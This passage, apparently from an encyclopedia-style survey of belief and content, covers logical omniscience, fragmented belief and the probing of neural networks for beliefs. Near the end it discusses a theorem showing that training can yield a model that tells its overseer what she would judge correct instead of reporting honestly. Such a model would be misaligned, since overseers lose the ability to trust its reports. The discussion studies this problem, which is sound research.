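Jago replies that Ana must overlook an obvious step somewhere, but that there is no definite fact about which one, as in the sorites paradox. This explains why we can never catch her overlooking it, but it doesn't explain what an impossible world is like from her point of view. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises that question about his own chess in a 2026 essay, *Logical omniscience*. He supposes that he makes a move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. If he had in mind an impossible situation in which the move was safe, it is unclear what that situation could have been. Perhaps the opponent's bishop couldn't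 reach its square, or perhaps it was no threat when it got there. But he knew perfectly well what the bishop could do, and had failed only to put together what he knew.

Impossible worlds are also awkward for anyone who explains belief in terms of information. No state can indicate, in Stalnaker's sense, that 8,051 is prime, because 8,051 isn't prime under any conditions. Correlation therefore can't explain how Ana's belief state came to include a world in which 8,051 is prime, or why it no longer includes that world once she finishes her divisions. The explanation would have to come from how she reasons.

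### Explicit belief and awareness

Computer scientists tried to separate what a system believes from what follows from its beliefs. In "A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief" (1984), Hector Levesque replaced worlds with situations, which can leave a sentence without a truth value or make it both true and false. If some of Ana's situations don't settle whether it is windy, she needn't explicitly believe that it is either windy or not. She can also believe that it is raining, and that either it isn't raining or the street is wet, without believing that the street is wet. A situation that makes "it is raining" both true and false satisfies both beliefs even if the street is dry in it. But Ana is still a perfect logician in a weaker logic, since she believes everything that follows from her beliefs in that logic.

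In "Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning" (1988), Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern kept ordinary worlds and added a list of the sentences the agent is aware of. The agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is true in every world in her belief state and is on the list. Ana has never thought about the factors of 8,051, so "8,051 = 83 × 97" isn't on her list and she doesn't explicitly believe it. Logicians are still developing this approach, for example in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025).

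The list can block any unwanted conclusion, but it consists of sentences, which sets of worlds were supposed to make unnecessary. It also fails in ordinary cases of mathematical ignorance. Suppose Ana writes down "8,051 = 83 × 97" and wonders whether it is true. She is aware of the sentence, and it is true in all her worlds, so by the definition she explicitly believes it. Fagin and Halpern allow a stricter reading, on which she is aware of a sentence only if she can work out whether it is true in the time available. But then the list just records what she can work out, and the sets of worlds don't help explain why she can work out one sentence and not another.

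### Ignorance about sentences

Stalnaker kept ordinary worlds and proposed that Ana's ignorance is about a sentence. She doesn't know whether "8,051 = 83 × 97" expresses the necessary truth or a necessary falsehood. This is contingent, since people could have used the numerals differently. Her belief state can therefore include worlds in which the sentence expresses a falsehood, and she rules those worlds out when she does the arithmetic.

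Some ignorance does work like this. Schwarz imagines saying "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit" while walking around in a T-shirt. He is confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which equals 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and is unsure only about how the Fahrenheit scale works.

Ana's case is different because she knows how decimal numerals work and how to multiply. Field objected that the truth of a mathematical sentence follows from the rules that give its words their meanings. If Ana knows the rules, the sentence is true in every world compatible with her knowledge, and she is omniscient again. Schwarz makes a similar point by describing how he explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with the digits *a* and *b* equals 10*a* + *b*, or 9*a* + (*a* + *b*). Since 9*a* is always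 divisible by 3, the number is divisible by 3 exactly when *a* + *b* is. He writes that she already knew each step, even if one takes the steps to be about language. His bad chess move is an even harder case, since he made no mistake about any sentence.

Scott Soames argued in 1987 that coarse contents fail even for beliefs already about language. His example concerns ancient astronomers who used the names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" without knowing that both named Venus.

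1. The astronomers believed that "Hesperus" named Hesperus and "Phosphorus" named Phosphorus.
2. If a name contributes only the thing it names to the content of a sentence, they believed that "Hesperus" named Venus and "Phosphorus" named Venus.
3. In every world where that is true, one thing has both names. By equivalence, they therefore believed that "Hesperus" named Venus, "Phosphorus" named Venus, and one thing had both names.
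4. Anyone who believes a conjunction believes each part of it. So they believed that one thing had both names, which is exactly what they had not discovered.

Impossible worlds don't block the argument if words such as "and" and "something" work normally in them, because step 3 requires only that. Soames concluded that contents have structure, as sentences do. Stalnaker can reject step 2 by saying that the report in step 1 describes the worlds as the astronomers took them to be, and in many of those worlds the two names belong to different bodies. This is a reasonable account of what they believed. But it means that the words in a belief report may not contribute what they usually do, so we have to know a good deal about a believer to tell which set of worlds the report describes.

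### Beliefs in fragments

In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), Lewis recalled that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. No world fits all three beliefs, so a single set of worlds representing his beliefs would have been empty, and he would have counted as believing everything. Lewis said instead that his beliefs had been in fragments, and that he drew on different fragments in different situations and never on all of them at once. Stalnaker proposed the same in *Inquiry*. On this view, each of a person's actions can follow from a coherent picture of the world even if they don't all follow from the same one.

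Elga and Rayo turned the idea into a decision theory. They start from a crossword clue that asks for a six-letter English word ending in MT. Many people who can easily spell "dreamt" fail to solve it. Elga and Rayo therefore ask what information such a person can use and when, instead of what information she has. They represent her by an access table, in which each row pairs a type of situation with a coherent credence function. Her credence that "dreamt" is spelled D-R-E-A-M-T is high in the row for working on the puzzle with that word in mind, and low in the row for working on it without that word in mind. She should choose the action with the highest expected utility according to the credences in the row for her current situation.

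Elga and Rayo also require her to respect obvious logical connections, but only between sentences she is attending to at the time. This avoids the trouble with chains, because the steps of a long proof can be in different rows. Thinking is attending to one sentence after another, and the whole table changes each time to include what has just become obvious.

For example, one of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

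((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

The bet would look worth taking if Watson's credence in the sentence were above 5%, and at first sight the sentence might well be true. But when he looks at it piece by piece, he sees that the part before the middle "and" is true exactly when it is sunny, while the rest is true only if it is windy and not sunny. The whole sentence is therefore a contradiction, and he declines the bet. For Elga and Rayo, looking at the next piece is itself an option with an expected utility, like reading the note before the bomb goes off. Someone who remembers benefiting from careful thought has good reason to continue.

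They get these results by combining fragments with Stalnaker's claim about sentences. They treat Watson's early doubts as credences in worlds where words like "and" work abnormally. Fragments alone could not handle the case of the warehouse machine, because its belief that there are 8,051 crates and its belief that there are 83 × 97 crates are the same set of worlds, and so cannot be separated into different fragments.

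Even within a row, the theory sets a high standard. Elga and Rayo report an example from Sinan Dogramaci in which a poker player attends to "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart". According to the theory, she must immediately give the probability that it is one or the other as 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52, though many sensible players would need a moment. Elga and Rayo expect a realistic account of what people find obvious to be too messy for a short mathematical description. Schwarz similarly objects that people can often put two or three facts together but fail with seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that explains this. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from an alternative on which people fail to draw conclusions because of how they process representations. The alternative seems closer to Ana's position, since she has all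 the information in one place and still has 23 divisions to do.

### Beliefs as answers to questions

An example from *Inquiry* suggested another approach. William III of England believed in 1700 that he could avoid war with France. Avoiding war entails avoiding nuclear war, but it would be strange to say that he believed he could avoid a nuclear war with France. Seth Yalcin, who developed the approach in *Modality and Inquiry* (2008), treats belief as relative to a question, and a question as a way of dividing up the possible worlds. Suppose for simplicity that William's question is whether there will be a war, and that there are worlds with peace, worlds with a conventional war and worlds with a nuclear war. His question divides them into two cells:

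{peace} and {conventional war, nuclear war}.

An answer has to consist of whole cells. "There will be no nuclear war" is the set {peace, conventional war}, which splits a cell, so it isn't an answer to William's question and he has no belief about it either way.

The approach needed an account of how such beliefs guide action, and Stalnaker had doubted that there was one. *Questions in Action* (Hoek 2022) gives one. In its first example, Juliet finds a note with a smudged phone number ending in 6300, recognises it as Romeo's and rushes to his house. Nobody is in, so she goes to a phone booth to call him and finds that she can't remember the last four digits. She has an answer to "Whose number ends in 6300?" but none to "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?", even though the answers are true in the same worlds. On Hoek's account, a choice raises a question if a full answer to it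 would settle how each option turns out. Believing an answer guides only the choices that raise its question. In those choices, the believer avoids any option that is worse than another in every world where the answer is true.

In Hoek's account, people miss many consequences of their beliefs but do believe the parts of them. Anyone who can tell you the date can tell you the month, because "What month is it?" is part of "What date is it?" But "How many murders were there in Detroit?" is not part of "How many murders were there in Michigan?" So Mandy, a student in Arizona, can guess that Michigan had about 150 murders last year and then, when someone mentions Detroit, say that Detroit alone had over 200. The case is close to a real experiment, in which one group of students gave a median estimate of 200 murders a year for Detroit and another gave 100 for all of Michigan.

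Deduction helps Mandy by connecting the two questions. She forms a view about both numbers together, so new information about Detroit then also changes her view about Michigan. This has a practical benefit, because before she made the connection, a bookmaker could have sold her one bet that Michigan had few murders and another that Detroit had many, at odds that guaranteed her an overall loss.

"Is the number divisible by 83?" is part of "What is the number?", because the larger question has a cell for each number and the smaller one groups those cells together. On the question-relative accounts, anyone who believes that there are 8,051 crates must therefore also believe that the number is divisible by 83. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal make this objection in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief* with the example of Chip, who knows that the security code on his card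 is 107. He also knows what a prime number is, and he is wondering whether his code is one. All the question-relative accounts imply that he already believes it is, relative to the question of what the code is. In *Idle Questions*, Kipper (2024) applies similar objections to Hoek's theory in particular and adds that its link between belief and action is too rigid.

Yalcin had suggested that people miss consequences because fine distinctions are demanding to represent. A question with *n* cells takes log₂ *n* bits, rounded up. Kipper and colleagues reply that chess players face a different difficulty. Specifying the position on the board takes about 133 bits and saying whether there is a forced checkmate takes only one, yet a player can take in the position at a glance and not see the mate in the time she has. She is limited by computation, as is someone looking for the factors of 8,051.

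They therefore define believing something as being disposed to use an algorithm that makes one act on it, usually quickly, in the circumstances normally associated with that belief. Someone who believes that there are 8,051 crates might have to answer "How many crates are there?" promptly. Someone who believes that they fill 83 rows of 97 would also have to answer promptly about rows. Ana acquires the second belief when she has done her divisions, and the counting machine never does. The account also explains why beliefs tend to come in groups. The standard test for divisibility by 6 includes the test for 2, so people who believe that 294 is divisible by 6 usually believe that it is divisible by 2, but someone who had memorised the multiples of 6 might not.

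This fits the factoring example better than any of the alternatives. But context has to supply both the circumstances associated with each belief and the information on which the believer is supposed to act. Kipper and colleagues leave both to be specified case by case, so the account depends on an observer's choices just as the robot designer's list of runs does. Computer scientists have taken a similar step by measuring information relative to a receiver's computing power.

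### Whether interpreters do better

One might expect this problem to be worse for interpretivists, because they assume from the start that believers are rational. If Lewis's principle of rationalization relies on standard decision theory, Karl is certain of every necessary truth, and an interpreter can't explain why Watson looks at the note by ascribing doubts to him.

Hoek shows that the problem arises even if beliefs are sentences in the head rather than sets of worlds. Many theorists, among whom he names Dennett and Stalnaker, hold that someone who believes p is generally disposed to act in ways that would be best if p were true. Suppose Mandy believes p, and p entails q. If one option is better than another in every world where q is true, it is also better in every world where p is true, since q is true in all of those worlds. So her belief in p already leads her to avoid the worse option,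 and she acts exactly as if she believed q. For an informational theorist, this concerns only the effects of belief, but Dennett holds that acting this way is all that believing q requires, so on his view Mandy does believe it.

Interpretivists can avoid this problem in a way that correlation doesn't allow. The register correlates as perfectly with there being 83 × 97 crates as with there being 8,051. But an interpreter who knows how long people take to factor numbers has good reason to deny that Ana believes both. Lewis and Dennett both allow for such lapses. Hoek discusses minimal rather than ideal rationality in a chapter of *Unstructured Content*, edited by van Elswyk, Kirk-Giannini and colleagues.

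Lewis and Dennett didn't give a rule for how far to relax the assumption of rationality. If the interpreter decides that Ana is bad at factoring only after she fails, his interpretation predicts nothing, which was Dennett's complaint about ascribing beliefs to a lectern. To predict her failure, he has to know something about how she stores information and what she can do with it in the time available, but the intentional stance was supposed to let him ignore such facts about her internal workings.

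The two sides come closest in Elga and Rayo's theory, which ascribes a family of beliefs and desires to someone if it predicts roughly the same dispositions as her table does. A high credence in one row can't be enough for belief, because the crossword solver would then believe both that "dreamt" is spelled D-R-E-A-M-T and that it isn't. Nor can belief require a high credence in every row, because she would then not believe that it is spelled that way. Each row is still a distribution over possible worlds, but what someone believes depends on which interpretation fits her best, as interpretivists say. Schwarz would prefer a model of how agents retrieve information that doesn't depend on the details of their brains, but he isn't sure that there is one, because a failure of retrieval may be due to something as particular as a badly indexed memory.

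## Since 2021: looking for information-based beliefs in neural networks

Lewis never expected anyone to collect all the physical facts about Karl and work out his beliefs from them. Collecting the facts is much easier with an artificial neural network. A network consists of layers of simple units, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next. Researchers can record all these numbers, which are called activations. They can also record the weights, which are set during training and determine how each layer responds. Chalmers therefore thinks interpretation is more of a real-life task for AI systems than it was for Karl. On his view, the activations encode attitudes that are currently active, and the weights encode standing ones, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France.

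A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word of a text, and its behaviour may be a poor guide to what it believes. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, recalls Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out the right answers to sums. Investigators found that his success depended on the questioner knowing the answer, because he was picking up unintended cues. Grzankowski argues that we can infer a child's or a crow's intelligence from its behaviour partly because we know that its brain resembles ours. We have no such background knowledge about a language model trained on much of the internet, so he recommends studying what its inner states represent.

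### Reading a network with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. To find out whether a layer represents cats, researchers show the network many pictures, record the layer's activations for each, and label each record "cat" or "no cat". They adjust the probe until it sorts the records correctly and then test it on records they held back. The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each activation by a number, add up the results and classify the record as "cat" if the total is high enough.

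Researchers can also use probes to look for propositions. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Belinda Li and colleagues gave language models short texts about small worlds, such as one with a chest and a key. They treated each text as specifying a set of possible situations, which they called an information state, and trained a probe to recover from the model's activations whether each proposition was true, false or undecided in that state. An information state is very like one of Hintikka's belief states, and the activations don't have to contain any sentences for a probe to recover it.

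When such a probe succeeds, an informational account might seem to imply that the layer believes what the probe reads there. The difficulty is that a layer's activations are a deterministic function of the input, as *Conditional probing* (2021) notes in its description of the method. The same text always produces the same activations. Suppose a certain pattern of activations occurs only when the text implies that the key is in the chest. Then every text that produces the pattern already implied it. In Shannon's terms,

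information about the key in the activations ≤ information about the key in the text.

Processing an input can lose information about its subject but can't add any. If carrying information were enough for belief, a page printed with the sentence "The key is in the chest" would believe that the key is in the chest. A network with random weights may also preserve much of the information in its input, so a probe can have some success even on a network that has learned nothing.

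### The encrypted message

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Xu and colleagues proposed a way to measure what does change between the input text and the later layers. They observe that an opponent's encrypted messages carry a great deal of Shannon information about his plans, even if nobody who intercepts them can read them.

Suppose a general has eight equally likely plans and sends the one he has chosen in a cipher. Each possible message could have come from only one plan, so a message carries 3 bits about the plan. A spy who can't break the cipher still has to give each plan a probability of 1/8.

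To measure usable information, one first chooses a family V of predictors, which are the rules that a given reader is able to apply. If a predictor gives a probability of *q* to what turns out to be true, its surprise is log₂(1/*q*). H(V) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the family can achieve without seeing the message, and H(V, message) is the lowest it can achieve after seeing it. Then

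usable information = H(V) − H(V, message).

| Reader | Surprise without the message | Surprise with the message | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't break the cipher | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Can narrow the plans down to two | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Has the key | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

If V contains every possible rule, usable information is the same as Shannon information. For a more limited reader, decrypting the message increases the usable information, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out. But a layer may also hold a lot of information about something in a form too convoluted for a later model to use much of it, according to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026). So a network's early layers can put some of what the text implies into a form that the later layers can use, even though the network can't add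 to what the text implies.

This partly explains what Ana gains by factoring 8,051. The number carries full information about its factors, but the machine that counts crates can't use that information. However, the measure is an average over many cases. If the number were always 8,051, a predictor that ignored its input and always answered "83 and 97" would always be right, so the usable information would be zero. The measure therefore describes a general skill at factoring, and doesn't explain how someone can be ignorant of a single necessary truth.

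It also depends on the choice of V, much as a robot's knowledge depends on the designer's list of runs. But the choice is less arbitrary for a network, because what matters is what its later layers can do with the activations. A probe is a stand-in for those layers, and if it is more powerful than they are, it may decode information that they can't.

### A network that learned Othello

The best-known experiment of this kind tested both what information a probe can read from a network and whether the network uses it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network learned to predict a legal next move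 from lists of moves, such as "F5, D6, C3", without being given the rules or shown a board.

One version of the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on tournament games. After training on random games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't simply memorised games, Li and colleagues removed from the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The network trained on the remaining games had an error rate of 0.02%.

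The list of moves already carries all the information about the board, and a short program can work out the board from it. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives each probe's error rate at the layer where it did best.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on tournament games | Trained on random games |
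|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The comparison with the untrained network is important because a probe might recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and compute the board from them. If that explained the 1.7% error rate, the same kind of probe should also have done well on the untrained network, as long as the activations there preserved the moves. It got about a quarter of the squares wrong, so training had evidently made the board much easier to read. Li and colleagues concluded from the linear probes' poor results that the representation was essentially nonlinear, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later reported linear representations in the same network. A probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the information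 is absent or hard to use.

A probe can also succeed by reading something that plays no part in the network's predictions. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations and observed what the network did:

1. They gave the network part of a game and used the probe to read the board from its activations.
2. They chose one square, say a white E6, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read it as black.
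3. They made the same change in each of the later layers, which would otherwise have taken in unaltered information from earlier in the game.
4. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

They counted every illegal move that the network predicted and every legal move that it missed. In 1,000 cases where the altered board could arise in a real game, the network averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 for its original predictions. In another 1,000 cases where the altered board could never arise through legal play, it averaged 0.06 errors, against 2.59. The network could not have learned which moves follow the impossible boards by memorising games, since no legal game contains those boards.

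These impossible boards are also evidence about what the activations represent. The random games were only lists of moves, with no physical discs. If the possible worlds are all the legal games, "E6 is black" is the set of games in which the moves so far have left E6 black, so representing the board is the same as representing that the moves belong to a certain group. But every impossible board corresponds to the same set of legal games, the empty one, yet the network predicts different moves for different impossible boards. To describe these states, a possible-worlds theorist has to include situations in which someone has set up the board by hand. In those situations the board differs from the one the moves would produce, and the network's predictions follow the board.

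Correlation alone can't explain this result, because the altered states never occurred in training and so never correlated with anything. They presumably get their content from their parts, since the network had learned to represent each square separately. Stalnaker needed a similar explanation for beliefs that can't be true under optimal conditions.

The finding holds in more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

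### Probabilities over hidden states

The moves in an Othello game determine the board position, so the Othello network never needs to represent uncertainty about it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for something closer to credences in transformers, the kind of network most language models use.

Their simplest example is a source that prints a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 chosen by a fair coin toss, and then starts again. An observer who begins reading partway through doesn't know which stage comes next, so she gives each a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first digit she sees is 1.

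- If the source was about to print its fixed 0, it couldn't have printed a 1, so this possibility contributes 0.
- If it was about to print its fixed 1, it was certain to do so, and the coin toss is next. This contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3.
- If it was about to toss the coin, it had an even chance of printing a 1, and the fixed 0 is next. This contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

The contributions add up to 1/2, which was the probability of seeing a 1. She divides each contribution by this total and gets a probability of 2/3 that the coin toss comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. She repeats the calculation for every further digit, starting from her latest probabilities.

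| Digits seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Coin toss is next | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same forecast for the next digit, but the forecasts for later digits differ. After 0, 1 the observer knows that the coin toss is next and that a 0 comes after it. After 1, 0 she is unsure where she is in the cycle. A network learns only to predict the next digit, but if it discarded this difference, it would make worse predictions one step later. Shai and colleagues therefore expected a well-trained network to distinguish such states.

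Shai and colleagues tested this on two more complicated sources. For a source with three hidden states, the ideal observer's probabilities form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. They fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the three probabilities, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the probabilities among the inputs, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not a product of the fitting method.

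The other source prints two random bits and then a third that depends on both. An ideal observer can be in 36 states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. Shai and colleagues measured how far apart these states were in the network's activations. The distances matched the differences between the observer's probabilities closely (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and the differences between her forecasts much less closely (0.31). For this source, the map worked only when they combined activations from all the layers.

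This is roughly what an informational account of credences requires, namely a state that occurs under training conditions only when the probabilities have certain values. It is evidence that the network carries this information, but not that the network uses it. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network carries out Bayesian updates, and they acknowledge that a hand-built transformer solves the second task without representing the probabilities linearly. Their sources also had only three to five hidden states. Ordinary language would have far more hidden states than a network has activations, so a network could represent the probabilities only in compressed form.

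### Information and use together

Chalmers says that, in general, probes track information (what causes a state), while interventions test use (what the state causes). The Othello experiment provides evidence of both. He thinks altering the network's internal board state strengthens the case that the network really has an attitude whose content is the position of the discs. He counts such a state as a generalised propositional attitude, which doesn't require a mind.

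Evidence of use can be misleading without evidence of information. Chalmers gives the example of a language model, studied by Meng and colleagues (2022), that completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They corrupted the activity produced by the tower's name until the model no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activity in one place at a time to find where this brought the answer back. A layer in the middle of the network was especially important. After researchers retrained that layer to produce "Rome", the model even advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. Yet it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower". Because the change affected only some uses of the supposed belief, it is doubtful that the model had come to believe that the tower is in Rome.

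Finding a concept in a model is also not enough to find a belief. Researchers can now break down a model's activations into millions of features, including one that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. But as Chalmers points out, if the concepts of killing and humans are both active, the model might be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Feng and colleagues (2024) made some progress on this problem by training one probe for names, another for countries, and a third that detects which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

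The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has turned the ideas of information and use into explicit conditions. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), she holds that a pattern of activations represents a feature of the input only if

- the pattern carries information about the feature
- the system uses that information to perform its task
- the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the feature.

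The Othello network meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on a theory of misrepresentation. Suppose the probe reads E6 as black when the moves have left it white. The probe may have misread the activations, or the network may have misrepresented the board. If the network's predicted moves fit a black disc on E6, the mistake is probably the network's. But calling it a mistake assumes that the network's internal state means "black" even when E6 is white.

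*Representation in large language models* rejects the third condition. Harding wants misrepresentation to explain failure, as representation explains success, but a mostly inaccurate representation can still make a system reliably successful at its task, as with the monkeys' alarm calls, most of which were false. This is a good reason not to use errors as a test for finding representations. But it doesn't show that there could be beliefs that can't be false, and Chalmers still requires any adequate theory of content to allow for misrepresentation.

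### Probes for truth

A probe for the Othello board needs labels for the contents of each square, which a program can supply. Chalmers notes that labels for truths about the world at large are much harder to supply. Researchers have nevertheless trained probes to separate true sentences from false ones on many subjects, hoping to learn what a language model believes. In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that two such methods failed to generalise in basic ways, for example from plain statements to their negations.

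Suppose the training sentences include "Paris is in France", which is true and common, and "Paris is in Spain", which is false and rare. A probe that detects how common a sentence is will classify both correctly, but it will also classify the true sentence "Paris is not in Spain" as false, because people rarely write that either. Fodor's disjunction problem applies to the probe, since the training examples don't determine whether it detects truth or something that usually accompanies truth.

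A probe that marks both a sentence and its negation as true can't be reading a belief state in Hintikka's sense, unless that state is empty. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four standards that a representation should meet to count as belief-like, and argued that none is enough on its own.

| Standard | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | A representation that has little to do with what is true |
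| Coherence | One that marks a sentence and its negation as true |
| Uniformity | One that works for geography but not for chemistry |
| Use | One that a probe can read but that has no effect on what the model does |

The first two standards closely resemble the two halves of Davidson's principle of charity, though Herrmann and Levinstein apply them to inner states rather than to a speaker's behaviour. So even a search that starts from activations needs some of the interpreter's assumptions to decide which of a network's many patterns are candidates for belief. The standards also can't require perfect coherence, since no real system draws every consequence of what it represents. Herrmann and Levinstein aim to balance theory against such practical limits.

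### One model and several theories

Goldstein and Levinstein make the broadest recent case that language models represent the world in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They take a condition from each of five theories of representation, instead of defending a single theory, and argue that language models satisfy all five conditions.

| Condition | Part of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Inner states carry information about the world | Probes can read the Othello board |
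| Those states cause behaviour | Altering the board state changes the predicted moves |
| They support familiar patterns of reasoning | Networks develop models of places, dates and hidden processes |
| Their structure mirrors what they represent | After examples of only north and east, GPT-3 could also identify south and west |
| A process of selection produced them | Training keeps the weights that reduce errors |

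The last condition comes from theories that explain content by function. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that natural selection and training both create a standard for what counts as working normally. For this reason, they argue, it doesn't matter that selection works on random mutations while training adjusts weights in whatever direction reduces errors.

They also reply to the objection that a model trained only on text has no contact with the things it seems to write about. They point out that cats are among the causes of what people write about cats. A state also doesn't need to be caused by what it represents. A barometer's reading represents a coming storm, but the storm doesn't cause the reading. A drop in air pressure causes both.

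Research from 2025 strengthened the evidence that language models use the information they carry. Studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, traced the steps by which it turned particular inputs into outputs. When it wrote poetry, features for possible rhyming words became active before it wrote the line that would end in one of them. It also combined separately stored facts to answer a question, and the same features responded to a concept in English, French and Chinese. Another new method trains a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Goldstein and Levinstein welcome it as a way around the limits of probes. But a model that can answer arbitrary questions is powerful enough that, like a probe, it may do decoding that the model under study doesn't do itself.

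Not all the results support their case. Some models that have learned a fact in the form "A is B" can't produce it in the form "B is A", a problem much like Juliet's with Romeo's number. Other researchers found that models can do well at navigation tasks even when their internal maps are not very coherent, and that the Othello network may choose its moves by thousands of separate rules. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the representations in such cases exist but are very complex and depend heavily on context.

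Their evidence also comes from different systems. The board is represented in a small network that only plays Othello, the hidden processes in other small transformers, and the compass directions in GPT-3. This makes it likely that networks of this general kind can satisfy each condition. Showing that a language model represents the world on all these theories at once would require finding a single state in a single model that meets all five conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein do not conclude that language models have beliefs. They hold that belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they consider the evidence for these suggestive but inconclusive.

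### Answers that nobody can check

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a large class of training methods can't guarantee that a model will report any beliefs it has about matters that its developers can't check. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value that the system itself considers most probable, so an honest answer can be false.

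One of their examples is an AI that learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct. A human engineer checks its answers and rewards the ones that agree with her own judgement. Suppose that she never makes a mistake during training, but would miss some subtle faults in harder code. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An honest system that can recognise faults gives the right answer every time in training and earns the full reward.
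2. A system that predicts what the engineer would say gives the same answers and earns the same reward.
3. The two systems give different answers only about code with faults that the engineer would miss, and the training contains no such code.
4. If the training method has no preference between systems that do equally well in training, it may therefore produce either.

The outcome is worse if the engineer makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict. Only a system that repeats her mistakes then earns the full reward, so every system that earns it is dishonest.

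The first result is a new version of an old problem, because the system's answers in training fit both the goal of reporting its beliefs and the goal of agreeing with the engineer, just as Ana's choices fitted both the ordinary interpretation and its mirror image. Lewis could appeal to what the system would do with harder code to distinguish these goals, but a developer who observes the answer to a harder case may be unable to tell whether it is right.

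For simplicity, Friedl and colleagues represent a system's beliefs as a causal model of its environment, and they don't try to explain what makes a particular model the one the system believes. They also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. It is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about something that has no counterpart in the system's own model.

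The theorem covers only training methods that depend on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine a network's internals. Friedl and colleagues suggest using these to provide feedback. But a probe for correct code also needs labelled examples. If the labels come from the same engineer, a pattern that means "this code is correct" and one that means "the engineer would call this code correct" will fit them equally well. Researchers can try to separate the two by planting faults they know about but the engineer doesn't. This tests the probe only on faults that somebody already understands, and researchers would have to assume that it works the same way on the rest.

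## Since 2019: whether these accounts avoid the vocabulary of human psychology

Friedl and colleagues could prove a theorem about an AI system's beliefs without explaining what makes them beliefs. Other writers worry that researchers apply psychological words to machines too freely. Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, see little harm in words such as "memory" and "reinforcement", which have separate meanings in psychology and computing, or in broad ones such as "learning". They recommend more caution with "awareness", "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind", which they call rich psychological concepts because of their long and complex histories in cognitive science.

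Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others, and in 1978 two psychologists asked whether chimpanzees have it. The question was hard to answer because a chimpanzee that seems to know what another animal believes may only be following a rule about behaviour, such as that an animal will go to the container where it saw someone put food. Psychologists had to develop new experiments to separate the two explanations. In 2018 a neural network called ToMnet passed a test of this kind after training only on the behaviour of simple agents in a grid. Shevlin and Halina think psychologists would say that it reads behaviour and doesn't attribute mental states. They still consider the result important because it shows that a system can pass the test by reading behaviour alone.

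Shevlin and Halina also worry that a reader who learns that a machine is "intrinsically motivated" may conclude that it has desires or even moral responsibilities. Familiar words can also lead researchers to miss what is new about a machine. In 2019, image-recognition systems needed far more examples than people do and made bizarre mistakes that people don't make, yet they beat people at some medical imaging tasks. Shevlin and Halina suggest that a new concept might describe this mixture of strengths and weaknesses better than "perception" does.

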